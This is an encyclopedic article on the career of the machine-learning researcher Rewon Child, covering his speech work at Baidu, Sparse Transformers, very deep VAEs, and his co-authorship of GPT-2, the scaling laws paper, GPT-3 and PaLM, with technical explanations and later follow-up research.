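# Rewon Child: career and research from Baidu and OpenAI to Google Brain, Inflection AI and Microsoft AI

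## The career in outline and the early speech research at Baidu

Rewon Child is a machine-learning researcher whose papers range from speech recognition at the Chinese internet company Baidu to several of the best-known language models of 2019 to 2022. Child co-wrote the papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the text-generating models that brought OpenAI to wide notice, and OpenAI's first paper on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's average error to its size, data or training compute. Child also co-wrote the papers on two larger models from other companies, Megatron-Turing NLG from Microsoft and NVIDIA and PaLM from Google. Child led more technical research on Sparse Transformers, which process long sequences with less computation, and on very deep variational autoencoders, which explain images through hidden variables. Child was later on the founding team of the start-up Inflection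 AI, which Microsoft hired to form its division Microsoft AI.

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Most large language models are Transformers, neural networks that stack many layers of attention. Attention lets each position in a sequence draw information from other positions, so that a pronoun, for example, can draw on the noun it stands for. Training adjusts numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a broad body of data before anyone adapts it to a particular job.

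### Employers, works and dates

No single source covers the whole career. Child mentions working at OpenAI, Inflection and Microsoft, and on the Megatron-Turing and PaLM models, on an undated personal homepage. The *Rewon Child* page on dblp, a public computer science index, lists publications with years and co-authors but no employers, and was last updated on 25 April 2024. The best evidence for an employer is usually the affiliation given with Child's name at the head of a paper.

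Four of Child's papers list his affiliation as Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab: *Active Learning for Speech Recognition*, by Huang, Child and colleagues (2016); *Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting*, by Arık, Kliegl and colleagues (2017); *Reducing Bias in Production Speech Models*, by Battenberg, Child and colleagues (2017); and *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, by Battenberg, Chen and colleagues (2017). *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, by Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), lists his affiliation as NVIDIA.

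| Date of the work | Employer | Works | Main co-authors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to July 2017 | Baidu | Four speech papers | Adam Coates, Sanjeev Satheesh, Hairong Liu | Author lines of Huang and colleagues, Arık and colleagues, Battenberg and colleagues (May 2017) and Battenberg and colleagues (July 2017) |
| February to April 2019 | OpenAI | GPT-2, Sparse Transformers | Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever, Scott Gray | Child's homepage; dblp for Sparse Transformers only |
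| January to November 2020 | OpenAI | Scaling laws, GPT-3, Image GPT, distribution augmentation, very deep VAEs | Alec Radford, Mark Chen, Heewoo Jun, David Luan | Child's homepage for the employer; dblp for dates and co-authors |
| January 2022 | NVIDIA | Megatron-Turing NLG | Mohammad Shoeybi, Jared Casper, Bryan Catanzaro | Author line of Smith and colleagues |
| April 2022 | Google, by inference from the model | PaLM | Aakanksha Chowdhery, David Luan | Child's homepage and dblp, neither with an employer |
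| Undated | Inflection AI, then Microsoft AI | Company roles | | Child's homepage |

These are publication dates, which can differ from employment dates because research can take a year to reach print and authors often keep the affiliation under which they did the work. Child's homepage has no dates for joining or leaving any employer. It also doesn't list Baidu, NVIDIA or Google as employers. Child mentions Megatron-Turing and PaLM there as collaborations, in a paragraph that opens with OpenAI, so anyone who relied on the page would miss NVIDIA and might well take Megatron-Turing for OpenAI work.

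The author line of Smith and colleagues rules that out, since it lists Microsoft and NVIDIA staff separately and puts Child with NVIDIA. It does not show how long Child stayed there. If each paper came out while Child still held the corresponding job, the NVIDIA period fell between November 2020, the date of the last OpenAI paper, and April 2022, the date of PaLM. It would then have lasted at most about seventeen months, and could have been much shorter.

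The move from Baidu to OpenAI is harder to date. Apart from conference versions of two Baidu papers, dblp lists nothing by Child between July 2017 and April 2019. The GPT-2 report, which dblp does not list, narrows the gap a little because OpenAI released it on its own website in February 2019. Child therefore changed employers sometime within a period of roughly nineteen months, and no paper shows what Child was working on in late 2017 or in 2018.

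The free tool *pastalog*, which predates the Baidu papers, plots a neural network's error during training and lets the user compare several runs on one chart. It carries a 2016 copyright in Child's name, and its code is hosted under the GitHub account rewonc, which links that account to Child.

### Collaborators who recur

Child wrote papers with several of the same people at more than one company. Heewoo Jun co-authored the Baidu paper on bias and, three years later, Image GPT and the distribution augmentation paper at OpenAI. David Luan co-authored Image GPT and, at Google, PaLM. Child's most frequent co-author at OpenAI was Alec Radford, who is on five of the six papers dblp lists from those years. Child wrote the sixth, on very deep VAEs, alone.

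Other links come from Deep Speech 2, the Baidu speech recogniser that all four of Child's speech papers cite and three use as a baseline, a training recipe or a tool. Its first author, Dario Amodei, was later the last-named author of both the scaling-law paper and GPT-3. Jared Casper and Bryan Catanzaro, who also co-wrote Deep Speech 2, were both at NVIDIA by the time of Megatron-Turing. An old author page on NVIDIA's blog, *Andrew Ng and Bryan Catanzaro*, still lists Catanzaro as a research scientist at Baidu's Silicon Valley lab. Nothing on record confirms that Child reached NVIDIA through these acquaintances, though it would be a natural guess.

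### Choosing which recordings to transcribe

The Baidu lab built "end-to-end" speech recognisers, in which a single neural network turns sound into text. Older systems chained together many hand-built parts. None of the four papers has a statement of which author did what, so Child's share of the work is unknown. Child is second of six authors on the earliest, Huang and colleagues' paper of December 2016.

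It starts from the fact that a recogniser of this kind needs thousands of hours of transcribed audio, and people have to type the transcripts. Active learning tries to use that labour well. The current model scores a pool of untranscribed clips, people transcribe only the highest-scoring ones, and training continues with the new material. In speech recognition, clips usually scored higher when the model was less confident about them. One version of the score averages the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible letters. Another measures how low a probability the model assigns to its best guess at the transcript.

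Huang and colleagues tested a different score, expected gradient length. The loss is the model's error on an example, and the gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, showing which way and how strongly that example would push the parameter during training. A clip with a long gradient would change the model a lot. Since nobody has transcribed the clip yet, the method averages over possible transcripts, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to it:

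score(x) = Σ p(y | x) · ‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖²

Here x is the clip, y is a possible transcript, ℓ is the loss and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The sum is over all possible transcripts, but their number grows exponentially with clip length, so in practice the team summed over only the 100 most probable.

Earlier researchers had justified gradient length intuitively, as the "expected model change". Huang and colleagues gave a statistical argument for it. The choice of clips to label determines the distribution of the training data. With many examples, the estimated parameters scatter around the true ones in proportion to the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which averages the products of the gradient's entries over that distribution. More information therefore means less scatter and less variation in the loss on test data.

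Minimising that variation directly is hard, so the team instead maximised the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the expected squared gradient length. This substitution is the weak step, because the sum can be large when the gradients are enormous in a few directions, even if the data leave the model poorly determined in all the others. The sum also does not depend on the test recordings.

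The team trained a base model on 190 hours of transcribed speech, about 100,000 clips. They then used each method to select part of a 1,700-hour pool of about 1.1 million clips, and measured errors on a separate 156 hours of speech. With a fifth of the pool selected, the gradient method had a word error rate 11.09% lower than random selection, in relative terms, and a character error rate 11.58% lower. Huang and colleagues judged this equivalent to random selection with two fifths of the pool, so they claimed that the method halves the labelling needed.

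The character error rates match only roughly, at 9.59% against 9.28%. The gradient method's lead over the confidence scores also shrinks quickly, and by two fifths of the pool almost any active learning method would have worked about as well. At that point the word error rate was 21.26% for the gradient method, 21.37% and 21.51% for the two confidence scores, and 22.75% for random selection.

The two confidence scores ranked the clips in much the same order, but gradient length showed no visible correlation with either. The team looked at clips that gradient length rated highly and entropy did not, and found short recordings of silence, background noise and filler words. They left open whether these were junk or examples that an end-to-end recogniser needs to train on. A score based on squared gradients is likely to favour outliers, so the clips may well be junk. The team named robustness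 to outliers as future work.

### Small devices and live transcription

Two of the 2017 papers deal with products. In one, Arık and colleagues built a detector for a single spoken keyword, "TalkType", with only about 230,000 parameters, few enough to run on a phone. It reached 97.71% accuracy at one false alarm every two hours, on test clips with moderately loud background noise.

In the paper on bias, Battenberg and colleagues worked on recognisers that must transcribe while the speaker is still talking, which makes them less accurate. They found that enlarging the network was a poor way to recover the lost accuracy. Doubling the parameters cut the word error rate from 18.46% to 17.46%, but in the slowest cases the last words arrived some 26 seconds late. A redesigned network reached an error rate of 15.74% with a delay of 153 milliseconds.

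### Three ways from sound to text

The July 2017 comparison is closest to Child's later work, because one of its three designs relies on attention. In all three, the network has to learn to match sound to letters while it learns to transcribe. A second of speech is split into about a hundred slices but corresponds to perhaps a dozen letters, and nobody has marked which slices belong to which letter.

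Deep Speech 2 uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the network outputs a letter or a blank at every time step. Removing the repeats and blanks leaves the transcript. Many output strings reduce to the same transcript, so CTC adds up their probabilities. It calculates each string's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its outputs at each time step, which assumes that a letter depends only on the audio and not on the letters before it. That assumption is wrong for written language, where a "u" is likely to follow a "q" whatever the audio.

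The RNN-Transducer still sums over alignments but removes the assumption by adding a second recurrent network, which reads the letters produced so far one at a time and carries a memory forward. The attention model does not use explicit alignments. For each new letter, it computes a weighted average over the entire encoded recording, with new weights. Because it is not constrained to move from left to right, it can stop too early or return repeatedly to the same stretch of sound. For one clip of silence, an attention model produced "i want to get to get to get to" and continued in a similar way.

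Battenberg and colleagues trained all three models on the same data and tuned each separately. They used a public benchmark of telephone calls in two parts (Switchboard and CallHome), Baidu's collection of about 10,000 hours of speech, and a smaller set of recordings from the *Wall Street Journal* corpus. Each model had about 120 million parameters in the large-scale tests, and the networks for the *Wall Street Journal* recordings were smaller. The figures below are word error rates in per cent, all obtained using a separate language model.

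| Design | Switchboard | CallHome | Baidu, development set | Baidu, test set | Wall Street Journal | Wall Street Journal, forward-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 9.0 | 17.7 | 15.9 | 16.44 | 10.08 | 13.78 |
| RNN-Transducer | 8.1 | 17.5 | 15.6 | 16.50 | 14.05 | 22.38 |
| Attention | 8.6 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 16.48 | 14.07 | 19.19 |

The abstract claims that the two newer designs, without any language model, beat the best reported CTC models that use one. On Switchboard both beat the CTC baseline, with error rates of 8.5% for the transducer and 8.6% for attention, but on CallHome attention falls just short of it. A previously published system that combines CTC with Gram-CTC, a variant that predicts groups of letters, has the lowest error rates in the table, at 7.3% on Switchboard and 14.7% on CallHome. The abstract also claims that the transducer outperforms CTC on Baidu's data. It does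 on the development set, but CTC is ahead on the test set by a margin too small to matter. The conclusion states more cautiously that the three designs "perform roughly the same".

They expected the transducer to be the next generation of speech models, and argued for it on the grounds that it was more convenient to use. To get its best result on Baidu's data, CTC had to track 2,000 candidate transcripts and use a large language model throughout the search. The transducer tracked only 32 and needed the language model only to re-rank them at the end, because it had learned an implicit language model from the training transcripts.

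On the *Wall Street Journal* recordings that advantage vanished and CTC clearly performed best, which Battenberg and colleagues attributed to a lack of training data for the other two models. CTC also lost the least accuracy in forward-only networks, the kind that live transcription requires. Attention models lost the least accuracy under compression. The team trained some that compressed a second of audio into about three encoded steps, which reduces computation because attention has to process every step for each letter it produces.

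## Research that Child led: Sparse Transformers and very deep VAEs

The Baidu team reduced the computation attention needed by compressing the audio first. At OpenAI, Child worked on reducing the computation within attention itself. *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (2019) introduced a Transformer that skips most of the comparisons attention normally makes. Child is the first of four authors, ahead of Scott Gray, Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work.

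The models in the paper are autoregressive, meaning they generate data one element at a time, basing each on the earlier ones. The team treated text, images and sound all as long strings of bytes. Even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels is 12,288 bytes long, because every pixel takes three bytes, one each for red, green and blue.

### Attention in two steps

In a layer of attention, each position computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Position i compares its query with the keys of the positions it may draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

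output(i) = Σ w(i, j) · v(j), summed over every j in S(i)

Here w(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, v(j) is the value at j, and S(i) is the set of positions that i can attend to. In full attention, S(i) contains every position up to and including i. Each of the n positions requires up to n comparisons, so the work grows with n², and doubling the sequence length quadruples it.

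Before removing any comparisons, the team examined how a 128-layer network used them by plotting its attention weights after training on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square. Many early layers drew mostly on neighbouring pixels. Layers 19 and 20 divided attention between rows and columns. Most of the later layers gave weight to very few positions. A few layers, though, drew on pixels all over the image depending on its content, which no pattern chosen in advance can reproduce.

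The strided pattern copies the division into rows and columns. One attention step covers the previous l positions, where l is the stride, and another covers every l-th earlier position. Suppose the stride is 128 and information has to get from position 3,000 to position 10,000. The gap of 7,000 is 54 strides plus 88. In the first step, position 3,088 draws on position 3,000, 88 places back. In the second, position 10,000 draws on position 3,088, exactly 54 strides back. Any earlier position can be reached this way, but the intermediate position has to carry the information without any input from the later position that will use it.

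The local step requires about l comparisons per position and the strided step about n/l. Their sum is smallest when l is the square root of n, which makes the total for the whole sequence about 2n√n. For n = 16,384, l is 128. Full attention compares 16,384 × 16,384 pairs, about 268 million, while the two sparse steps, with 128 positions each, compare about 4.2 million in total, 64 times fewer. These counts include pairs in which a position attends to a later one, which an autoregressive model must not do. Without those pairs, the totals are about 134 million and 3.2 million, a reduction of about 42 times.

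A stride suits images, where a pixel's column matters, but in text nothing special links a letter to the one 128 places before it. For text, the team used a fixed pattern that cuts the sequence into blocks. Each position draws on its own block in one step and on the last c positions of every earlier block in the other, so those last positions have to serve as summaries of their blocks. Setting c to 1 proved too limiting, but values of 8, 16 or 32 worked well with blocks of 128 or 256. In the main text experiment, the team used 32 out of every 128 positions, so each position could still draw on about a quarter of everything before it, and the saving was closer to fourfold than 64-fold.

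### Memory and kernels

To compute gradients, training works backwards through the network using intermediate results from the forward pass. These include the attention weights, and at 16,384 positions one full table of them takes about half a gigabyte at two bytes per number. Each layer has one such table for every attention head, which is one of the attention calculations the layer runs in parallel. About thirty tables would fill the 16 gigabytes of memory on the graphics processors the team used. The team therefore discarded the weights after use and recomputed them during the backward pass, which took more arithmetic but much less memory. Recomputation alone let them train networks with full attention and hundreds of layers at this length.

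Graphics processors handle solid blocks of numbers faster than scattered ones, so a sparse pattern can save arithmetic without saving time. The team wrote their own kernels, low-level programs for the processor, to gather the scattered positions into blocks. For the strided pattern, the kernels rearrange the sequence so that positions l apart sit next to each other, which turns the strided step into an ordinary local window. They also skip pairs with later positions, which halves the work.

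Very deep Transformers were hard to train in 2019. The team scaled down some of each layer's initial weights according to the number of layers, so that the layers' combined output was not too large relative to the input.

### The results of 2019

The paper's scores are in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen data using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The Sparse Transformer scored 2.80 on CIFAR-10, where the previous best was 2.85. On ImageNet-64, a much larger set of photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, it scored 3.44, and the previous best was 3.52. On Enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a copy of Wikipedia, it scored 0.99 with 95 million parameters. This matched a Transformer-XL with 277 million parameters and beat the 1.03 of a Transformer-XL close to its own size.

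The more useful comparison is with full attention on the same data, since records also depend on size and tuning.

| Data | Attention | Bits per byte | Time per training step, full attention = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enwik8 | Full | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Enwik8 | Fixed pattern | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Enwik8 | Strided pattern | 1.13 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full | 2.82 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed pattern | 2.85 | 0.87 |
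| CIFAR-10 | Strided pattern | 2.80 | 0.70 |

With the right pattern, sparse attention was faster and slightly more accurate than full attention, which is unusual for an approximation. Child and colleagues suggested that the patterns might suit the data or that full attention might be harder to optimise, but did not determine which. The loss on text was clearly worse with the wrong pattern, so choosing one required knowing the structure of the data beforehand. The speed-ups are far below 64 times, partly because these sequences are shorter than 16,384 and partly because attention is only part of a network's computation.

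Guaranteeing the Enwik8 model at least 12,160 bytes of context rather than 6,144 improved its score only slightly, from 0.9952 to 0.9908. The team also trained on raw recordings of classical music, with sequences of up to 1,048,576 steps. To fit that length into memory, they cut the model from 152 million parameters to 3 million, and sample quality fell quickly beyond about five seconds of sound. The million-step run mainly showed that training at that length was possible.

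### Sparse attention since 2019

The local half of the design has lasted best. *GatedFWA* (2025) places Sparse Transformers among the early work on sparse patterns and calls sliding-window attention an industry standard. In a sliding window, each token (a word or a piece of one) draws only on the tokens just before it. Developers usually combine these layers with full-attention layers, which replace the strided step in linking distant tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that alternate a 128-token window with full attention. The card attributes this arrangement to GPT-3, whose developers had adopted it from Sparse Transformers, and cites Child's paper.

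Other developers use full attention more sparingly. The researcher Chen Zhang writes on a personal blog that models usually have five to seven windowed layers for every full-attention layer. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists a model from November 2026 that has five layers with 1,024-token windows for every full-attention layer.

The compute needed for the remaining full layers still grows quadratically with the length of the text, which becomes a serious problem at a million tokens. Several developers have therefore replaced fixed patterns with learned selection, which can adapt to the input, as some layers of the 2019 CIFAR-10 network did. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens for each new one, and attention runs only on those with the highest scores. The design in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) first merges groups of neighbouring tokens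 into single entries, then selects among those entries and adds a sliding window for nearby detail. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), 38 of the 40 layers use a newer version of this compressed attention, and the other two use a sliding window.

Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, trained models of 109 billion parameters with and without learned selection to measure how much computation it saves. In the sparse version, each token attends to at most 2,048 others, in 16 blocks of 128, however long the text is. At a million tokens, this cut the computation for attention 28.4-fold. The measured speed-up was 14.2-fold for reading a prompt and 7.6-fold for generating text. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so some computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text, though it is much less than full attention requires. After extra training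 on long texts, the sparse model scored 72.12 on a long-context test, compared with 72.00 for full attention, but it scored about two points lower on a test of retrieving and re-ranking documents. The company has released MiniMax-M3, a model that uses the method.

The weak point is now choosing which blocks to attend to. *Lost in a Few Heads* (2026) points out that attention within the chosen blocks is exact, so any loss of accuracy must come from choosing the wrong ones. One of its examples, InfLLM-V2-8B, can run with either sparse or full attention, and scores far lower with sparse attention on a 32,000-token retrieval test. The strided pattern of 2019 did not have quite this problem, because each position could still reach every earlier one in two steps.

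### Two image papers from 2020

Child's next two papers on images came out in July 2020 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) tested whether the approach behind GPT-2 would work on images. The resulting models, known as Image GPT, learned to predict the next pixel without built-in knowledge that images are two-dimensional. The team then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on the output of one of its layers. If such a classifier does well, the network must have learned something about what the images contain.

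With 1.4 billion parameters, Image GPT reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this test, ahead of a standard network trained with labels. On the harder ImageNet, a model with 6.8 billion parameters reached 72.0%, according to an extended version of the paper, while a rival method, SimCLR, reached 76.5% with 375 million. Chen and colleagues chose to keep full attention, so they had to reduce the images to at most 64 by 64 pixels and 512 colours. They took only the weight initialisation from Sparse Transformers, and named sparse attention as one possible way to reduce the computing resources needed.

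Child's share is clearer in *Distribution Augmentation for Generative Modeling* (Jun, Child and colleagues, 2020), which lists Heewoo Jun and Child as equal contributors. The paper addresses overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. People who train image classifiers often rotate or distort the pictures to get more variety, but a generative model trained that way will produce rotated and distorted pictures. Distribution augmentation tells the model which transformation each training image has undergone, so the user can ask for untransformed images at generation time.

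A Sparse Transformer with 152 million parameters improved from 2.78 to 2.53 bits per byte on CIFAR-10 with this method. On ImageNet-64, where overfitting was less of a problem, the gain was under 0.01. Despite its better score, the CIFAR-10 model with 2.53 bits did much worse than one with 2.66 bits on the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of image quality (42.9 against 14.7, where lower is better). Jun and colleagues could not explain the disparity, though they suspected that the model was too small to keep so many transformations apart.

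### Very deep VAEs

An autoregressive image model is slow because it runs once for every value it generates, or 12,288 times for a 64 by 64 image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is faster because it draws hidden variables at random and then produces all the pixels from them together. But in 2020 VAEs had worse likelihoods than autoregressive models, meaning they assigned lower probability to real images. In *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* (2020), Child proposed that earlier VAEs had too few layers of hidden variables.

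The probability that a VAE assigns to an image x is hard to compute, since it involves every possible setting of the hidden variables z. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The encoder, q(z | x), is a network that estimates the hidden variables from the image, and E is the average over its estimates. The first term is high when the decoder, p(x | z), can rebuild the image from those estimates. The KL term measures how far the estimates depart from the prior, p(z), the distribution from which the model draws hidden variables when it generates an image. In a deep VAE, each layer of the prior depends on the layers before it, so p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₁, z₂), and so on.

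The argument depends on that product having the same form as an autoregressive model. For example, an autoregressive model might give the first pixel's value in a three-pixel image a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4 given the first, and the third 1/2 given both. The image then has probability 1/16 and takes 4 bits to encode. A VAE with three hidden variables can match this. The encoder copies each pixel into its own variable, the prior uses the autoregressive model's probabilities, and the decoder copies the variables back into pixels. The decoder reconstructs the image with certainty, so the first term is log 1 = 0. The encoder puts all its probability on a setting to which the prior gives 1/16, so the KL term is 4 bits. The bound therefore equals the autoregressive model's log-probability exactly. The same construction works for any number of pixels, given one layer for each value.

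This proves that a good solution exists, but not that training will find it, and training a deep VAE can easily go wrong. The copying solution would also be no faster than the model it copies, because it still generates one variable after another. A VAE is faster only if it learns to generate in fewer steps, for instance by setting the overall layout with a few variables and then filling in many details at once. The construction would need 3,072 layers for a CIFAR-10 image, one for each value, while the network that Child trained on those images had 45. The experiments therefore test the broader idea that depth helps, and the proof is mainly a reason to try deeper networks.

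To separate depth from size, Child held the number of parameters constant and made groups of layers draw their hidden variables independently, which lowers the effective depth. The deeper versions had lower loss. Child then trained larger models and compared them with the PixelCNN family, autoregressive models that slide small filters over the image instead of using attention. The table gives bits per byte, and the VAE's figures are upper limits because they come from the bound.

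| Model | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Gated PixelCNN | 3.03 | 3.57 |
| PixelCNN++ | 2.92 | – |
| Very deep VAE | 2.87 | 3.52 |
| Sparse Transformer | 2.80 | 3.44 |
| Sparse Transformer with distribution augmentation | 2.53 | 3.42 |

The VAE beat the PixelCNN models with fewer parameters, but it did not beat Child's own Sparse Transformer, so the paper's claim in its title to outperform autoregressive models holds only for the PixelCNN family. The stronger result was speed, as the VAE generated samples thousands of times faster than the PixelCNN models. Child also trained a very deep VAE on photographs of faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. An autoregressive model would need more than three million steps to generate one picture of that size.

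A better likelihood score does not guarantee better-looking images either, as the distribution augmentation results had shown. Much of the score depends on fine texture and noise that people hardly notice.

Child wrote in the paper that diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, can be seen as very deep VAEs. Diffusion models came to dominate image generation in the following years, and VAEs were used mostly as components of them. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, uses diffusion to generate a compressed version of an image and a VAE's decoder to turn it into pixels.

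## Shared work on large language models, from GPT-2 to PaLM

The papers on Sparse Transformers and very deep VAEs have few authors, so the order of names is a fair guide to who did the work. The best-known language-model papers have more, from six for GPT-2 to 67 for PaLM, and Child is not the first author of any of them. Two of them, the scaling laws and GPT-3 papers, include a contribution statement that lists what Child did.

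### GPT-2

The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Developers at the time usually fine-tuned a pre-trained model by training it further on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. The GPT-2 team skipped this step, an approach researchers call zero-shot use. They wrote the task into the text and let the model continue, for instance by adding "TL;DR:" after an article to get a summary.

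GPT-2 showed that a model can pick up tasks merely by learning to predict text, but it often did them badly and was not yet a practical way to do them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, that GPT-2 scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100, which by 2020 was more than 35 points behind the best system. More surprisingly, GPT-2 could translate between French and English to some extent, even though OpenAI had filtered the training text to keep only English and only about 10 megabytes of French had slipped through.

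Child is the third of six authors on the GPT-2 paper, and Child's share of the work is unknown. On a personal homepage, Child uses the word "developed" for the Sparse Transformer but "coauthored" for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### The scaling laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model's loss falls as its size, training data and training compute increase. They trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding parameters, which turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. The training text came from an enlarged version of GPT-2's training set, which consisted of web pages linked on Reddit in posts with at least three karma. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each.

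Plotted on logarithmic axes, the losses fell along a straight line, which is the mark of a power law. For models with ample data, trained until they nearly stop improving, the fitted formula is:

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

L is the loss, N is the number of non-embedding parameters, and Nc is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³ whose value depends on how the text is split into tokens. A model with a billion parameters should have a loss of 88,000^0.076, or about 2.38. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, reducing it to 2.25. Increasing them tenfold instead multiplies it by about 0.84, reducing it to 1.99. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The returns diminish steeply, but regularly enough that a developer can estimate how well a large model will perform before paying to train it.

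The network's shape mattered much less than its size. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers.

The most influential result concerned how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. For each token, training takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to compute the gradients. Total compute is therefore C ≈ 6 · N · D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so for a given C, a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows in proportion to C^0.73. With ten times the compute, the model should be 10^0.73, or about 5.4, times larger, which leaves only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and advised stopping training early, at a loss about 10%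 above the level the model would eventually reach.

According to the contribution statement, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research. It credits Child, Tom Brown, Scott Gray and Alec Radford with "the optimized Transformer implementation", the code the team used to train the models. Fast code mattered because the study compared so many training runs. The statement does not connect Child with fitting the formulas or with the advice drawn from them.

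### The Chinchilla correction

That advice did not hold up. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's sister company DeepMind found that model size and data should grow equally, each in proportion to C^0.50. Their study is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained to test its conclusions. The difference between the two recommendations increases quickly as compute budgets grow.

| Increase in compute | Model size, 2020 advice | Training text, 2020 advice | Model size and text, Chinchilla |
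|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues left out in 2020 and the Chinchilla study counted. These make up little of a large model but can be more than half of a small one. By Pearce and Song's fit to the Chinchilla models, a network with a billion other parameters has about 47 million embedding parameters, under 5% of the total, while a network with 10 million others has about 10 million, or half. As small models grow, their non-embedding parameters therefore grow by a larger factor than the total, so counting only those makes the best model size seem to increase more steeply with compute than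 it really does.

To test this, Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula for the loss to simulate training curves for 20 models in the size range of the 2020 study. When they left out the embedding parameters, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five real models, all with under five million parameters, and got 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without them. The Chinchilla team had attributed the discrepancy to how the 2020 study lowered the learning rate during training, but that made less difference in these small experiments. The explanation is convincing, and it means that Kaplan and colleagues' measurements were sound for the models they trained, but that they were wrong to extend the trend to much larger ones.

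Kaplan and colleagues knew their laws had to fail at some scale. Under L(N), loss approaches zero as the parameter count N grows, but no model can predict text perfectly. Their formulas also contradict one another at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, where the loss predicted from compute falls below the lowest loss that much data allows. The Chinchilla formula avoids the first problem by adding a constant for the unpredictability of language.

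Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, call the 2020 paper foundational and credit Hoffmann and colleagues with the revised advice on compute. The scaling exponents may be less fixed than people assumed. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, improved them by adding layers to a network partway through training, although the usual view is that design changes shift the curve without making it steeper.

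### GPT-3

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, four months after the scaling laws paper. Brown and colleagues trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The loss stayed close to the power law over two more orders of magnitude in compute. The largest model, usually called "GPT-3", was ten times the size of any earlier language model that uses all its parameters for every token.

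The paper's main result was few-shot learning. The user writes a prompt with some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. A one-shot prompt has a single solved example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction. The table compares the percentage of correct answers on four tests with the best earlier results.

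| Test | Best earlier result | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.0 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 68.0 | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 85.6 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 44.5 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |

The TriviaQA result is the most striking, because the previous record-holder was a fine-tuned system that could also search 21 million documents. On other tests GPT-3 was far behind the specialised systems. On ANLI, a test of judging whether one statement follows from another, it scored between 34% and 40% depending on the section, when guessing would give about 33%.

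A bug had also left some test material in the training data, and retraining would have been too expensive. The team instead rescored the tests using only questions that did not overlap with the training text. On LAMBADA, 43% of the questions overlapped, but the score on the rest was 86.0%, almost the same as on the full test, so the overlap probably does not explain the result.

GPT-3 alternates layers of full attention with layers of local attention, as in the Sparse Transformer, but this can't have saved much arithmetic. GPT-3 processes at most 2,048 tokens at a time, and its layers are very wide, so most of the arithmetic lies outside the comparisons between tokens. By Kaplan and colleagues' operation counts, those comparisons would add only about 1.4% to the largest model's arithmetic even if every layer used full attention.

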